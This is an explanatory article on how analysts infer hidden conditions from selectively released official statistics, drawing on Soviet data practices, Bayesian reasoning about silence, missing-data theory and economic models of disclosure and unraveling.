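# How observers infer hidden conditions from selectively released official data

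## What is selectively released official data?

Selective release is the practice of publishing some true figures while withholding others. Nearly every statistical office, ministry and company does this to some degree. It becomes a problem for outsiders when the publisher chooses which figures to release based on their values. The gaps in the record then also provide information, though it is hard to use.

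The Soviet Union is the classic case. In the late 1920s its statisticians published detailed tables on industry. They published less during the five-year plans, and then nearly stopped. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *The Data*, found almost no absolute output figures for any sector of industry between 1938 and 1956. The government still published a yearly summary, but it filled less than a newspaper page and gave mostly percentages of a base that readers did not know. Allen, in *The Validity of Soviet Economic Statistics*, a paper written inside the CIA, calls this a "twenty-year data drought" in which even a report on samovar production was a state secret.

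The Soviet government compiled economic figures that it did not publish. During the Second World War, German troops captured a secret copy of the Soviet economic plan for 1941, which later reached the United States. It had 734 pages of tables, though even this version left out munitions. The public version was a 48-page pamphlet containing the text of a speech, according to Amory's (1953) lecture *The Availability and Validity of Economic Information on the USSR*.

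The shortage of published Soviet data ended in 1956. That February Anastas Mikoyan, one of the Soviet leaders, complained at the Twentieth Party Congress that the head of the Central Statistical Administration kept his data "under lock and key" and that economists could only recite old figures. Within weeks the administration was issuing general abstracts again, according to Kaser's *The Reconstruction of Soviet Statistics*. The first new handbook gave output for about 90 industrial products, and a 447-page volume on industry in 1957 gave it for 212. Nutter and colleagues considered the amount of output data available after 1956 large by normal standards. Officials still chose what to release, and coverage of chemicals, nonferrous metals and minerals was thinner than in the Soviet abstract of 1936.

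### Ways of curating true figures

The simplest way to release data selectively is to leave a figure out. Soviet money wages rose by about 500 percent between 1928 and 1940, and the government published the wage figures as a sign of progress. But Amory pointed out that it had stopped publishing its cost-of-living series, so outsiders could not work out what the wages bought. Even if the wage figures were accurate, readers could be badly wrong about living standards.

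Governments can also hide information temporarily by delaying its release. In 1933 the Soviet government published a volume celebrating the First Five Year Plan, with many figures on tractors and collectivized households. It included none on livestock, although the country had lost over two-fifths of its cattle in about four years. The livestock figures came out separately at a later date.

A publisher can also merge a sensitive number into a larger total. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) describes how Soviet censuses counted soldiers, prisoners and the inhabitants of secret towns using special procedures, then mixed them into the general results. The 1989 census total of 286.7 million people included about 4.3 million military personnel, but the census tables did not list them separately.

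Changing a definition is harder to notice, because the series appears to continue. From 1933 to 1954 Soviet grain figures measured the crop standing in the field, which is larger than the quantity that reaches the barn. Allen says that the Soviets made no secret of this switch and that some careless Western writers compared the two measures anyway. Changes in industrial statistics were disclosed less openly. In 1949 the category "mineral fertilizers" began to include ground natural phosphate, which raised reported output by about an eighth. Apart from some inconsistencies in the numbers, the only sign at the time was that the category's title no longer included a parenthesis listing its contents. Nutter and colleagues found no Soviet statistical source that drew attention to a change of definition.

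Finally, a publisher can print a figure but restrict who may read it. By the late 1970s the Central Statistical Administration was putting some population tables into volumes marked "For official use only". Tolts reports that each copy had a registered number and went to a fixed list of offices, and that libraries kept their copies in special storage, away from general readers. Democracies have milder versions of this practice. *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption* recounts, from press reports, a 2005 American case in which the head of the Bureau of Justice Statistics refused to cut a news release's references to harsher police treatment of black and Hispanic drivers. The Justice Department issued no release and posted the study online, where journalists failed to find it.

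### Falsification and missing data

All of these methods can work with only true figures. Falsification means publishing a figure that differs from the one the publisher holds or believes. In January 1934 Stalin announced a Soviet population of 168 million, while the statistical office's own estimate was about 160.5 million. A statistician who worked there recalled Stalin telling the office's head that he, Stalin, knew which figure to give.

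Allen treats controlled release as quite different from falsification, in concept and in practice, even though he thinks the Soviets usually meant it to mislead. Others group the two together. *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* puts the suppression of finished statistics in the same "crudest" class as the invention of numbers. That is reasonable if the aim is to judge officials' conduct. For someone trying to work out the hidden facts, Allen's distinction matters more. A true figure limits what the hidden ones can be, however cynically the publisher chose it, while an invented figure may limit nothing. (How far the published Soviet figures were in fact true is a separate question, and a later section takes it up.)

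Selective release is not always clearly distinct from falsification. *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022) examined three recent scandals in Argentina, Brazil and Greece and found that governments rarely published a number their statisticians knew to be indefensible. More often, officials supplied a convenient guess when nobody knew the real number, or switched to a method that gave a more favorable figure.

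Officials can select data by choosing the method of calculation, as they did with Soviet life expectancy. In 1967 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev declared that it had reached 70 years. Around 1970 the usual two-year tables gave about 69.4, which rounds to 69. The statistical office instead published a figure for a single year, and later one for a four-year period that came to exactly 69.50, both of which round to 70. The office plainly chose among the figures dishonestly, though each may have been calculated honestly.

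Official figures can also be false without the government having falsified them. Sandefur and Glassman, in *The political economy of bad data*, compared official statistics in several African countries with independent household surveys and found that the official numbers exaggerated progress. This was partly because governments misreported to foreign donors, and partly because front-line staff misled their own governments, in which case a ministry may pass on a bad number in good faith.

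Some figures are missing because the publisher never had them. Statistics from Tsarist Russia are poor, but Nutter and colleagues saw no indication of widespread suppression. Officials gathered industrial data mainly as a by-product of factory inspection and tax collection, and much of the economy fell outside both. The Soviet record has gaps of this kind too. Kaser distinguishes between series the authorities published in part, totals they chose not to publish, and quantities they did not compile, such as national accounts on Western definitions. Observers would be wrong to treat the last kind of gap as concealment.

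An analyst needs some reason to think a number exists before treating an empty cell as evidence. In the Soviet case, the reason was that central planning could not run without detailed reports. Amory inferred from this that rich statistical volumes were presumably still being issued in classified form, without having seen them.

Even that inference can be complicated, because one part of a state may lack data that another part holds. In the 1930s the Central Statistical Administration received no reports on the deaths of prisoners and exiles or on the number of executions. The office lacked these data because the state withheld them from its own statisticians, and Tolts counts this among the main reasons its population figures failed. A government can also choose not to collect data, for instance by refusing to fund a survey whose results it would dislike.

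### Motives for withholding

Embarrassment and military secrecy were both major motives for withholding Soviet data, and they are easy to confuse. Outsiders tend to assume embarrassment. When many kinds of population data disappeared from Soviet publications in the mid-1970s, foreign demographers noticed at once, but only much later could Tolts show that the data had been removed for different reasons. The military regarded the population's structure by age and sex as strategic information, and its pressure kept even the sex of newborns out of print. Data on internal migration were removed because they might reveal where strategic industry was growing. Infant mortality and death rates by age were removed for political reasons. Regional handbooks still printed mortality by age for a few places where the situation was good by Soviet standards, such as Belorussia and the Baltic republics, which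 is hard to explain by military need.

Lovett reports in *Turning Science into Fiction?*, a history of the censorship of Soviet population research, that the censors' index of forbidden information listed many population statistics under its military section, supposedly because an enemy could use them to count potential conscripts. The same statistics could also make the government look bad. The military classification is therefore weak evidence that officials withheld the statistics for military reasons, and quite possibly they had both military secrecy and the government's image in mind.

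Amory names military security and propaganda as the principles behind Soviet secrecy. He does not mention cost or doubts about quality, but these must also account for many of the gaps. In 1957 the Soviet centre was collecting current reports on more than 10,000 commodities, while that year's industrial handbook covered only 212 products. No handbook could have held them all, and most of the omitted ones were surely of no interest to a censor. The Soviet statistical authorities also worried constantly about the accuracy of the reports they received, which gave them a good reason not to print figures they distrusted.

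The motive for withholding a figure determines what the gap is evidence of. If officials hide embarrassing figures, a missing figure is probably a bad one. If they hide military strength, the missing figure may belong to the fastest-growing part of the economy. Nutter and colleagues believed that Soviet publications hid both weak sectors and booming military ones, and they concluded that nobody could tell whether the published sample made growth look too high or too low. An omission for lack of space is almost no evidence about the figure's value, and an omission for poor quality is better evidence about the measurement than about the thing measured. The observer wants to know the release rule, which is the probability that a figure is published given its value. Motives are the main clue to this rule, and the next section works through the arithmetic.

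### What an analyst can read, and who does the reading

An analyst has three things to work with. The most obvious is the published figure, which is useful only to the extent that the analyst understands how it is defined. For example, the fabrics that Soviet statistics counted as "silk" were mostly rayon.

Missing data can also be informative, particularly when a series stops. By the early 1950s the Soviet government had also stopped publishing systematic wage figures. Amory connected this with a change of policy, from letting money wages inflate to holding them steady, for which he said there were many other indications. He could not have inferred the change from the gap alone, which would more easily have suggested that wages had begun to look bad.

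The published figures also have to be consistent with one another. Nutter and colleagues compared Soviet series for iron ore, pig iron, coke, steel ingots and rolled steel, which should move more or less in step, and found that they did. Where the series diverged, there was a known reason. For example, ore output had grown faster than pig iron output because the quality of the ore was falling. Such checks can expose an unannounced change of definition and help researchers estimate missing figures. Kaser describes a team of American researchers who rebuilt the Soviet input-output table for 1966, which shows what each industry bought from every other. They worked from the published part of the table and scattered Soviet sources, testing their estimates for consistency as they went.

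Observers have different aims and sources. Intelligence services wanted to know what the Soviet economy could support in a war, and they could add captured documents and reports from embassy staff to the public record. Academic economists and demographers relied mostly on published material, and their results were used outside academia. In 1982 the dissident writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn cited Western demographers when he warned in *The Times* that the Russian population would halve within a century.

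Investors have money at stake when they read official data. When Argentina's official inflation rate lost credibility after 2007, private firms and provincial governments computed their own price indices. The difference directly cost holders of government bonds whose payments followed the official index, though this was a case of misreporting more than of withholding data. Citizens' groups sometimes collect missing numbers themselves, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and “Official” Statistics* describes.

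What a publisher releases can depend on the audience. Lovett distinguishes three audiences for Soviet population data under Brezhnev: foreigners, the Soviet public and domestic specialists. Papers meant for international audiences went through the strictest checks, partly because foreign experts were hard to mislead and the Soviet state had no power over them. Domestic specialists had access to tables that the public did not, though many resented how few they could see. Some secretly passed data to trusted colleagues and students.

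## How should beliefs change when the publisher chose what to show?

Suppose a ministry compiles one harvest figure a year and either publishes it truthfully or withholds it. An outside analyst estimates from past experience that the chance of a bad harvest is 30 percent. She thinks the ministry publishes bad figures with probability 0.2 and good ones with probability 0.9. This year the ministry publishes no figure.

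Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, because the odds after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the odds of a bad year start at 3 to 7. Silence has probability 0.8 if the year was bad and 0.1 if it was good, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds become 24 to 7, which is a 77 percent chance of a bad year.

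If the ministry does publish, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9 and the chance of a bad year falls to 9 percent. That is the right estimate for someone who has heard that the figure is out but has not read it yet. (Anyone who has read it simply knows.) Other release rules give very different answers from the same 30 percent:

| Chance of publishing a bad figure | Chance of publishing a good figure | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance of a bad year after silence | Chance of a bad year after publication |
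|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 8 | 77% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 41% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 5% | 66% |

What a ministry does with good figures affects the meaning of its silence at least as much as what it does with bad ones, though observers naturally focus on the bad ones. If a ministry publishes only half of its good figures, its silence may raise the chance of a bad year to just 41 percent. If it published 99 percent of them and hid bad years just as often, silence would put that chance at 97 percent. Gaps therefore deserve the most attention when the publisher reliably releases good figures. If silence is equally likely in good and bad years, it is not evidence of either.

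The last row describes a publisher that hides strength, as Nutter and colleagues thought the Soviets did with booming military industries. Silence is then evidence of strength, and an analyst who assumes the publisher is hiding weakness will revise her beliefs in the wrong direction.

The figure may also not exist. Suppose there is an even chance that the ministry never compiled it this year, whatever the harvest was like, and that otherwise the ministry follows the rule in the first row. Silence then has probability 0.9 in a bad year and 0.55 in a good one, and the analyst should put the probability of a bad year at 41 percent instead of 77. If she is sure that the figure exists but cannot choose between the rules in the first two rows, she can average them. With even odds on each rule, her estimate after silence is 53 percent.

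If an analyst knows which of these rules the ministry follows, none of them misleads her on average. Under the rule in the first row, the ministry is silent in 31 percent of years and publishes in 69 percent, and weighting 77 and 9 by those shares gives 30 again. Selective release can leave her uncertain, but it can push her beliefs consistently in one direction only if she is wrong about which rule the ministry follows.

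### The same observation under different rules

The best-known illustration is the Monty Hall problem. A game show prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 2 to show that it is empty. Should the contestant switch to door 3?

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses the Monty Hall problem to show that what we should infer from selected evidence depends on how it was selected. Suppose a contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch to door 3, which wins two times in three. This host had to open door 2 if the prize was behind door 3, but would have opened it only half the time if the prize was behind door 1, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favor of door 3. If the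 host always opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If he opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, the contestant should certainly stay.

The contestant sees the same thing in all three cases. Yudkowsky says the usual mistake is to update on door 2 being empty instead of on the host having chosen to open it.

Even the two-in-three answer assumes that the host picks at random when he has a choice. If he opens door 2 only when he must, then seeing it open means the prize is certainly behind door 3. If he opens door 2 whenever he can, the chance that the prize is behind door 3 is one half. Switching never lowers the contestant's chance of winning in this version of the game, but how much it helps depends on the host's habits, which the contestant doesn't know. Outsiders reading official data are often in the same position. They can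 tell which conclusion a gap in the data supports, but not how strongly.

Yudkowsky's other example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, both equally likely at the start. Someone who never lies flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Davis (2019) works out the arithmetic in a follow-up essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. If the reporter would have reported those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads, a probability of 0.89. If the reporter mentions all the heads and only the heads, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability that the coin favors heads is 0.06.

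Davis concludes that an observer with mistaken beliefs about the reporter can reach badly wrong conclusions without hearing a single false statement. For example, a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time will still produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and a reporter who wants people to think it favors tails could report only those.

This is correct, but observers are misled more by confidence in the wrong selection rule than by ignorance of the right one. If an observer thinks a reporter is equally likely to pick three flips at random or to mention only heads, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.51 that the coin favors heads. The observer correctly concludes that they have learned almost nothing about the coin.

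The 0.06 also depends on knowing that there were ten flips, because without that number nobody could count the tails. The equivalent for official data is knowing which series the publisher compiles, which outsiders often have to guess.

Having more than one reporter can help. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on this, because either the prosecution or the defense has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Davis adds that an unusually selective reporter's reports will differ from everyone else's, but that this check fails when all the reporters face the same pressures. The regional offices of a centralized state, for example, can all be subject to the same censor's list.

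Comparing sources is also harder than it looks. A commenter on Davis's essay proposed reading several newspapers with the same bias and treating any topic that only some of them covered as one they were suppressing. The commenter then rejected the idea because newspapers mostly leave things out for lack of space. The same objection applies to treating every product missing from a Soviet handbook as a secret.

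Davis proposes that reporters disclose how they select, writing that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". Statistical offices do this when they announce that they blank out any table cell covering very few people. A reader can then infer from a blank that the number is small, and has no reason to suspect anything worse. Another commenter doubted that disclosure would work for controversial subjects, where admitting to a filter hints at what it removes. This doubt seems right for governments too, since one that hides figures out of embarrassment will rarely announce the rule.

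Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite error of using selection as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome fact. An observer who already knows the best evidence for her own side has no reason to imagine that the other side is hiding more of it, so the facts the other side presents still count. This warning matters when reading figures from hostile governments, which are tempting to dismiss entirely. But it applies only to people who actually know the evidence for their own side, and most people probably overestimate how much of it they know.

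### Figures that embarrass their publisher

A figure that makes its publisher look bad is usually more informative than one that makes it look good. A variant of the Monty Hall problem shows why. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, consider a jailer who names c only when he has no alternative. If he says "b", a's chance of survival rises only from one-third to one-half. If he says "c", a can conclude that b will live and that he himself will die.

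Bad official figures deserve more weight than good ones partly because of the possibility of falsification. Suppose a ministry reports good years truthfully but prints a good figure in half of its bad years. A good figure then lowers the chance of a bad year from 30 percent to 18 percent, while a bad figure raises it to 100 percent, because the ministry prints bad figures only in bad years. If outsiders can check a figure independently, good and bad figures are equally credible.

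When a ministry publishes a bad figure, that is also evidence about how it decides what to release. Suppose an analyst thinks a ministry is equally likely to be candid, publishing 90 percent of all its figures, or selective, publishing 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad. If the ministry publishes no harvest figure for a year, her estimate of the probability that the harvest was bad rises from 30 percent to 66 percent. But suppose the ministry has published a bad figure for another year. A candid ministry is 4.5 times as likely as a selective one to publish a bad figure, so she becomes about 82 percent confident that the ministry is candid, and the missing figure raises her estimate only to 49 percent.

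If observers give more weight to embarrassing admissions, publishers have a reason to admit something minor to seem honest about everything else. Observers can also easily misjudge what a publisher finds embarrassing. A ministry asking for a larger budget may welcome alarming numbers, and a general may prefer that foreigners think his army is weak.

A publisher's favorable evidence can also have the reverse effect when it is unimpressive. The Gwern.net essay *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* models arguments as random draws around an unknown average. If someone picks which draws to show, a point below the current estimate of the average can rationally move that estimate up. For example, if an advocate shows the lowest draws available and they are only slightly low, the rest must be higher. Similarly, a government that had many results to choose from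 but boasts of a mediocre one may lower an informed reader's opinion of it.

### When the release rule can be ignored

Estimating a release rule is laborious, but analysts can sometimes skip it and treat the published figures as if nobody had selected them. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave the conditions under which this is safe. One of the two conditions for Bayesian inference is that the data are "missing at random": given the visible figures, the observed pattern of gaps would have been equally probable whatever the hidden figures were. A ministry that leaves out small districts to save space can meet this condition, as long as it publishes the size of every district and the analyst takes size into account. The condition fails if the ministry leaves out the districts with the most deaths, because the gaps then depend on the hidden death counts.

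Rubin's other condition is that the parameters of the process that creates the gaps be "distinct" from those the analyst wants to estimate. Roughly, learning how often figures go missing should not change her view of what she is studying. Suppose district reports get lost at random, but more get lost during a famine because clerks leave their posts. The number of missing reports is then evidence of famine, even though which reports are missing is no evidence about particular districts. An analyst who ignored the gaps would miss that evidence. According to Rubin, no weaker general conditions than these two guarantee that ignoring the gaps gives correct inferences.

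Grünwald and Halpern study a broader problem, in which the observer learns only that the truth lies somewhere in a set of possibilities. The matching condition, "coarsening at random", requires the message to be equally probable under every possibility it leaves open. When this condition holds, the observer can discard the possibilities the message rules out and rescale the probabilities of the rest. They prove that the structure of the messages guarantees the condition only if the possible messages never overlap, as when an office always reports which of several separate bands a figure falls into. If there are only two possible messages and they overlap, the condition fails except in degenerate cases. This happens in Monty Hall, where "door 1 or door 3" and "door 1 or door 2" share door 1. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds rather rarely.

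That conclusion is less discouraging for official statistics than it sounds. The publisher gives either the exact figure or nothing, and silence is compatible with every value. Because these messages overlap, the condition isn't guaranteed, but it can still hold. Grünwald and Halpern say missing-data problems are among the special situations where it often does. For example, it would hold if a fire in the archive had destroyed the figures. In official data, the publisher's motive is usually why the condition fails, and no theorem about the structure of messages can establish what that motive was.

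Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that observations alone can never rule out coarsening at random, the assumption that, given what was released, the decision to withhold the rest did not depend on its contents. They illustrate the problem with a drug trial in which some patients drop out. The researchers can measure how many left and how the others responded, but they cannot tell from either number whether the drug worked equally well on those who left. Similarly, a run of plausible published figures is no evidence that the missing figures were withheld for reasons unrelated to what they showed. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as archives or officials who worked with the full data.

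### Bounds for an unknown release rule

An analyst who knows nothing about the release rule can still calculate how much the hidden figures could change the total. Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) sets out the method. Suppose that 70 percent of a country's districts, all of equal size, report an average of 20 deaths per 1,000 people. The other 30 percent do not report, but experience elsewhere suggests that their rates lie between 10 and 60. The reporting districts contribute 0.7 × 20 = 14 to the national rate, and the others contribute between 0.3 × 10 = 3 and 0.3 × 60 = 18. The national rate is therefore between 17 and 32 deaths per 1,000.

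These bounds hold whatever the reason figures are missing, including deliberate concealment, as long as the published figures are true and death rates in the unreported districts lie between 10 and 60. The width of the bounds is the unreported share multiplied by the width of that range, 0.3 × 50 = 15, so better data from the districts that already report would not narrow them. The range must come from outside the published figures. Without an upper limit on the death rate in an unreported district, there is no upper limit on the national rate either.

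Manski's results on quantiles bound the median without any assumption about how bad a non-reporting district could be. The median district would be at about the 29th percentile of the reporting districts if all the non-reporting districts were better than them, and at about the 71st if all were worse.

But the bounds are often too wide to answer the question. If every district had reported last year and the national rate was 22, an analyst with a range of 17 to 32 for this year could not say whether mortality had risen or fallen. She can narrow the range by assuming more. For example, assuming that the silent districts are on average no better than the rest raises the lower bound from 17 to 20. This uses what she knows about motive without requiring precise release probabilities, and it is often a sensible compromise. However, the published figures cannot be used to refute an assumption about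 the silent districts, and anyone who rejects it can return to 17. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" because stronger assumptions allow stronger conclusions but make them less credible.

Official statisticians face the same choice when households do not answer their surveys. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, observes that government agencies commonly fill the gaps by assuming that nonresponse is random among households that share certain known characteristics, then publish single numbers with no measure of error. Official data are therefore complete partly because agencies make an assumption much like Rubin's.

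Some decisions need a single probability instead of a range. In *Robust Probability Updating*, Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015) derive one by guarding against the worst-case release rule. In their example, someone rolls a fair die and can announce either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If you hear the first announcement, the chance of a 3 can be anything from zero to one-third, depending on how the speaker chooses what to announce after a 3 or a 4. It is one-sixth if the speaker tosses a coin, one-third if the speaker always makes the first announcement after a 3 and the second after a 4, and zero if the speaker does the reverse. Most people would say one-quarter because they overlook the speaker's choice.

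Van Ommen and colleagues treat the problem as a game against a speaker who wants to make the result as hard as possible to predict. Under a standard way of scoring probability forecasts, the safest prediction is one-third each for 1 and 2 and one-sixth each for 3 and 4, which limits the expected loss whatever rule the speaker uses. They concede that real speakers rarely try to be as uninformative as possible, and mention companies that want to present their performance in the best light. Knowing that a publisher wants to look good is useful information that the worst-case method doesn't use, so the method suits cases where the motive is unclear.

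### Limits on computation

Even when the observer knows the release rule, the full calculation may be too large to carry out. Grünwald and Halpern give the example of 100 people, each of whom may or may not have a disease. There are 2^100 possible combinations, too many to list, and even checking which of them fit a series of statements such as "at least 7 people have the disease" can be hard. An observer who accounts for selection must also consider everything the publisher could have said for each combination.

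Abram Demski argued in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that the difficulty is more fundamental than size. His listener hears a series of statements from a speaker she believes is honest, and she does not rule out any computable procedure the speaker might be using to choose them. Demski claims that her beliefs about the facts then cannot be both computable and fully consistent, even if the speaker's next statement is easy to predict.

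Even when a publisher follows a simple rule, observers may be unable to work out what it will never release. In an example from computer science, a speaker runs every possible computer program, a few steps at a time, and announces each one that finishes. To work out which programs the speaker will never announce, the listener would have to know which ones run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this.

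This objection is serious for the ideal of a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but much weaker for the analysis of official statistics. A yearbook has a finite number of cells, and an analyst who compares three or four plausible release rules can compute the results on paper. She has no guarantee that her list includes the true rule, and she should say so.

A more ordinary problem, and probably a worse one in practice, is that people often cannot, as Grünwald and Halpern point out, describe the set of possible messages until they have received one. Few analysts write down in advance the probability that a given series will disappear in a good year. Most estimate it after the series has gone, when they already have a theory about why and can easily choose a number that supports it.

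## When does silence reveal the worst?

An analyst who knows what a publisher wants can sometimes deduce its rule for releasing data. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s, usually by modeling sellers who know the quality of their products, rather than ministries. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, only a publisher with the worst possible figure stays silent.

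Suppose a ministry holds a figure that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and it wants readers to think the figure is high. It must either publish the true figure or stay silent. If readers treated silence as uninformative, they would estimate 3, so a ministry with a 4 or a 5 would do better to publish. Only a ministry with a 1, 2 or 3 would then stay silent, and readers who realized this would lower their estimate to 2. A ministry with a 3 would then gain by publishing too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a ministry with a 2 would also publish, and only a ministry with a 1 would stay silent.

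Economists call this unraveling. Both sides can work through every step of the argument before the ministry announces anything. The argument implies that the ministry always publishes a 2 or better and never publishes a 1, so silence proves that the figure is 1.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can state the exact number of apples, give a vague label or leave the box blank, but cannot lie. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty. If the box is labelled "at least six apples", she should assume it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Similarly, if a ministry announces that steel output "exceeded 20 million tons", a sceptical reader assumes that it barely did.

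Grossman's proof starts from the assumption that two sellers with goods of different quality make the same statement. Buyers could not tell them apart and would pay a price between the two true values, so the better seller could earn more by stating his exact quality. In equilibrium, therefore, sellers with goods of different quality cannot make the same statement. The argument works even for a monopolist, and the buyers need no experience with the seller. They only have to work out which seller would gain by staying silent. This makes the result attractive for reading official data, where there is often one publisher and no record of what its past gaps concealed.

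Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", meaning that she assumes the worst consistent with what the salesman has told her.

The result holds only under several conditions. Disclosure must be verifiable, so that the publisher cannot state a false figure without being caught. Publishing must be free. Readers must be sceptical, and they must know that the figure exists and which way the publisher wants to push their estimate. The sections below relax these conditions one at a time, leaving verifiability until last. Later sections cover experiments on whether people reason this way, and whether AI developers' safety metrics meet the conditions.

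### When publishing is costly

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) added a fixed cost of disclosure. Suppose the ministry's figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and publishing costs it 0.1 in the same units. The ministry is indifferent at some threshold t. If it publishes, it gets t − 0.1. If it stays silent, readers estimate the average of the hidden figures, which is t/2. Setting these equal gives t = 0.2, so every figure below 0.2 stays hidden, and readers who see nothing correctly estimate an average of 0.1. The threshold here is twice the cost, so at a cost of 0.5 the ministry publishes nothing.

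Disclosing a figure can have drawbacks other than expense. For a company, the drawback is often what competitors could learn from the figure, and for a state it may be what an enemy could learn.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that, roughly, unraveling can still occur if publishing a figure never costs more than the gap between that figure and the worst possible one. Suppose publishing costs 0.4 in the example with figures from 1 to 5. A ministry with a 2 nets 1.6 by publishing, more than the 1.5 it would get if readers grouped it with a 1, so ministries still publish every figure except a 1.

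When publishing costs 0.6, two outcomes are stable. If readers take silence to mean 1, a ministry with a 2 publishes because it nets 1.4 instead of 1, so the readers are right. If they take silence to mean 1.5, a ministry with a 2 stays silent, again making the readers right. Bertomeu and colleagues favor the more generous reading, because a ministry with either figure would gain by proposing it and no ministry with a better figure would want to join. But an analyst who knows the exact cost could still need to know how other readers usually interpret a missing figure.

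Readers often don't know the cost either. Suppose it is 0 or 0.2 with equal probability, and only the ministry knows which. On the scale from 0 to 1, a ministry with no cost publishes every figure above about 0.14, while one with a cost of 0.2 publishes only those above about 0.34. One ministry may therefore publish a 0.15 while another hides a 0.3. This helps explain why publishers release bad news voluntarily. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to company managers' earnings forecasts and found many negative surprises, which models with a single fixed cost would rule out.

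Publishing can also do more harm as the figure rises, for example when a high number would expose military strength. Suppose secrecy rules forbid publishing anything above 0.8 and publishing is otherwise free. The ministry then publishes only figures between 0.43 and 0.8. Readers who see no figure estimate 0.43, and there is about a one-in-three chance that the hidden figure is a military secret above 0.8. The secrecy rules also let the ministry withhold weak figures, since without the rules it would have to publish almost everything. This is close to what Nutter and colleagues suspected of the Soviet Union.

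### When the figure may not exist

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied publishers who might have nothing to disclose and, if so, cannot prove it. Let p be the probability that the ministry has the figure. The figure is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishing it is free. The ministry hides figures below a threshold t.

Silence now has two sources. With probability 1 − p there is no figure, and the best estimate of the underlying quantity is 1/2. With probability pt the ministry has a figure below t, which averages t/2. At the threshold, the ministry must be indifferent between publishing t and staying silent, so t must equal the average across both sources:

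t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives t² = (1 − p)(1 − t)². Taking square roots and solving for t gives

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that the ministry has the figure | Threshold below which it hides the figure | Chance that a silent ministry is hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

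Even a small chance that a ministry has no figure lets it hide a surprisingly large number of bad figures. If that chance is 1 percent, the ministry can still hide the worst 9 percent of the figures it might hold. Readers who suspect concealment when the ministry publishes nothing are usually right, but they cannot tell where in that 9 percent the hidden figure falls.

Evidence that a figure exists is therefore valuable even without the figure. A footnote that cites an unpublished table raises p, and so does a captured document like the Soviet plan for 1941. If p reaches 1, the threshold falls to zero.

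Grossman also pointed out that a buyer who knows which facts matter can ask for them and learn something from a refusal. But someone buying a house cannot list every possible defect, and she cannot infer anything from the seller's silence about defects she has not thought of. Outside analysts have the same problem with data series they have never heard of.

Some parties gain when observers can't tell whether silence means a bad result. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) considers a firm that sells quality certificates and maximizes its profit by leaving some sellers uninformed, so that a seller without a certificate is not necessarily hiding a bad result. A regulator who wanted transparency would choose a less precise test that more sellers would take.

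A second publisher does not necessarily make the first more candid. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) models several biased senders who each have their own evidence about the same state. If messages are free, each sender uses the same disclosure threshold as it would alone, whether the others share its bias or oppose it. Readers still benefit from seeing more evidence. If messages are costly, each sender must also consider how much the others' disclosures will shift the reader's beliefs.

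### When readers do not know what the publisher wants

So far the ministry has wanted a high estimate, and readers have known it. But suppose that half of all ministries want a low one, perhaps to get a larger budget. The figures again run from 1 to 5, and readers take silence to mean 3. A ministry that wants a high estimate then publishes a 4 or a 5, and one that wants a low estimate publishes a 1 or a 2. The hidden figures still average 3, so the readers are right and unraveling never starts.

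Much less doubt than that is enough to stop unraveling partway. If four in five ministries want a high estimate, readers estimate a withheld figure at about 2.2, so a ministry that wants a high estimate withholds a 1 or a 2.

What a publisher wants outsiders to believe can also depend on the truth. Suppose a state with a weak army wants to seem strong, to deter attack, while one with a strong army wants to seem weak, to catch its enemies off guard. The strong state is happy to stay silent if outsiders take silence to mean weakness, and the weak state is happy to stay silent if they take it to mean strength, so no interpretation of silence pushes both of them to publish.

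Seidmann and Winter (1997) and Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) studied when full disclosure can still occur with such complicated preferences. The main requirement is that any set of values a silent publisher might have must include a worst case, meaning a value that no publisher with a different value in the set would want readers to believe. In the simple seller model this is always the lowest value, but the two armies have no such value.

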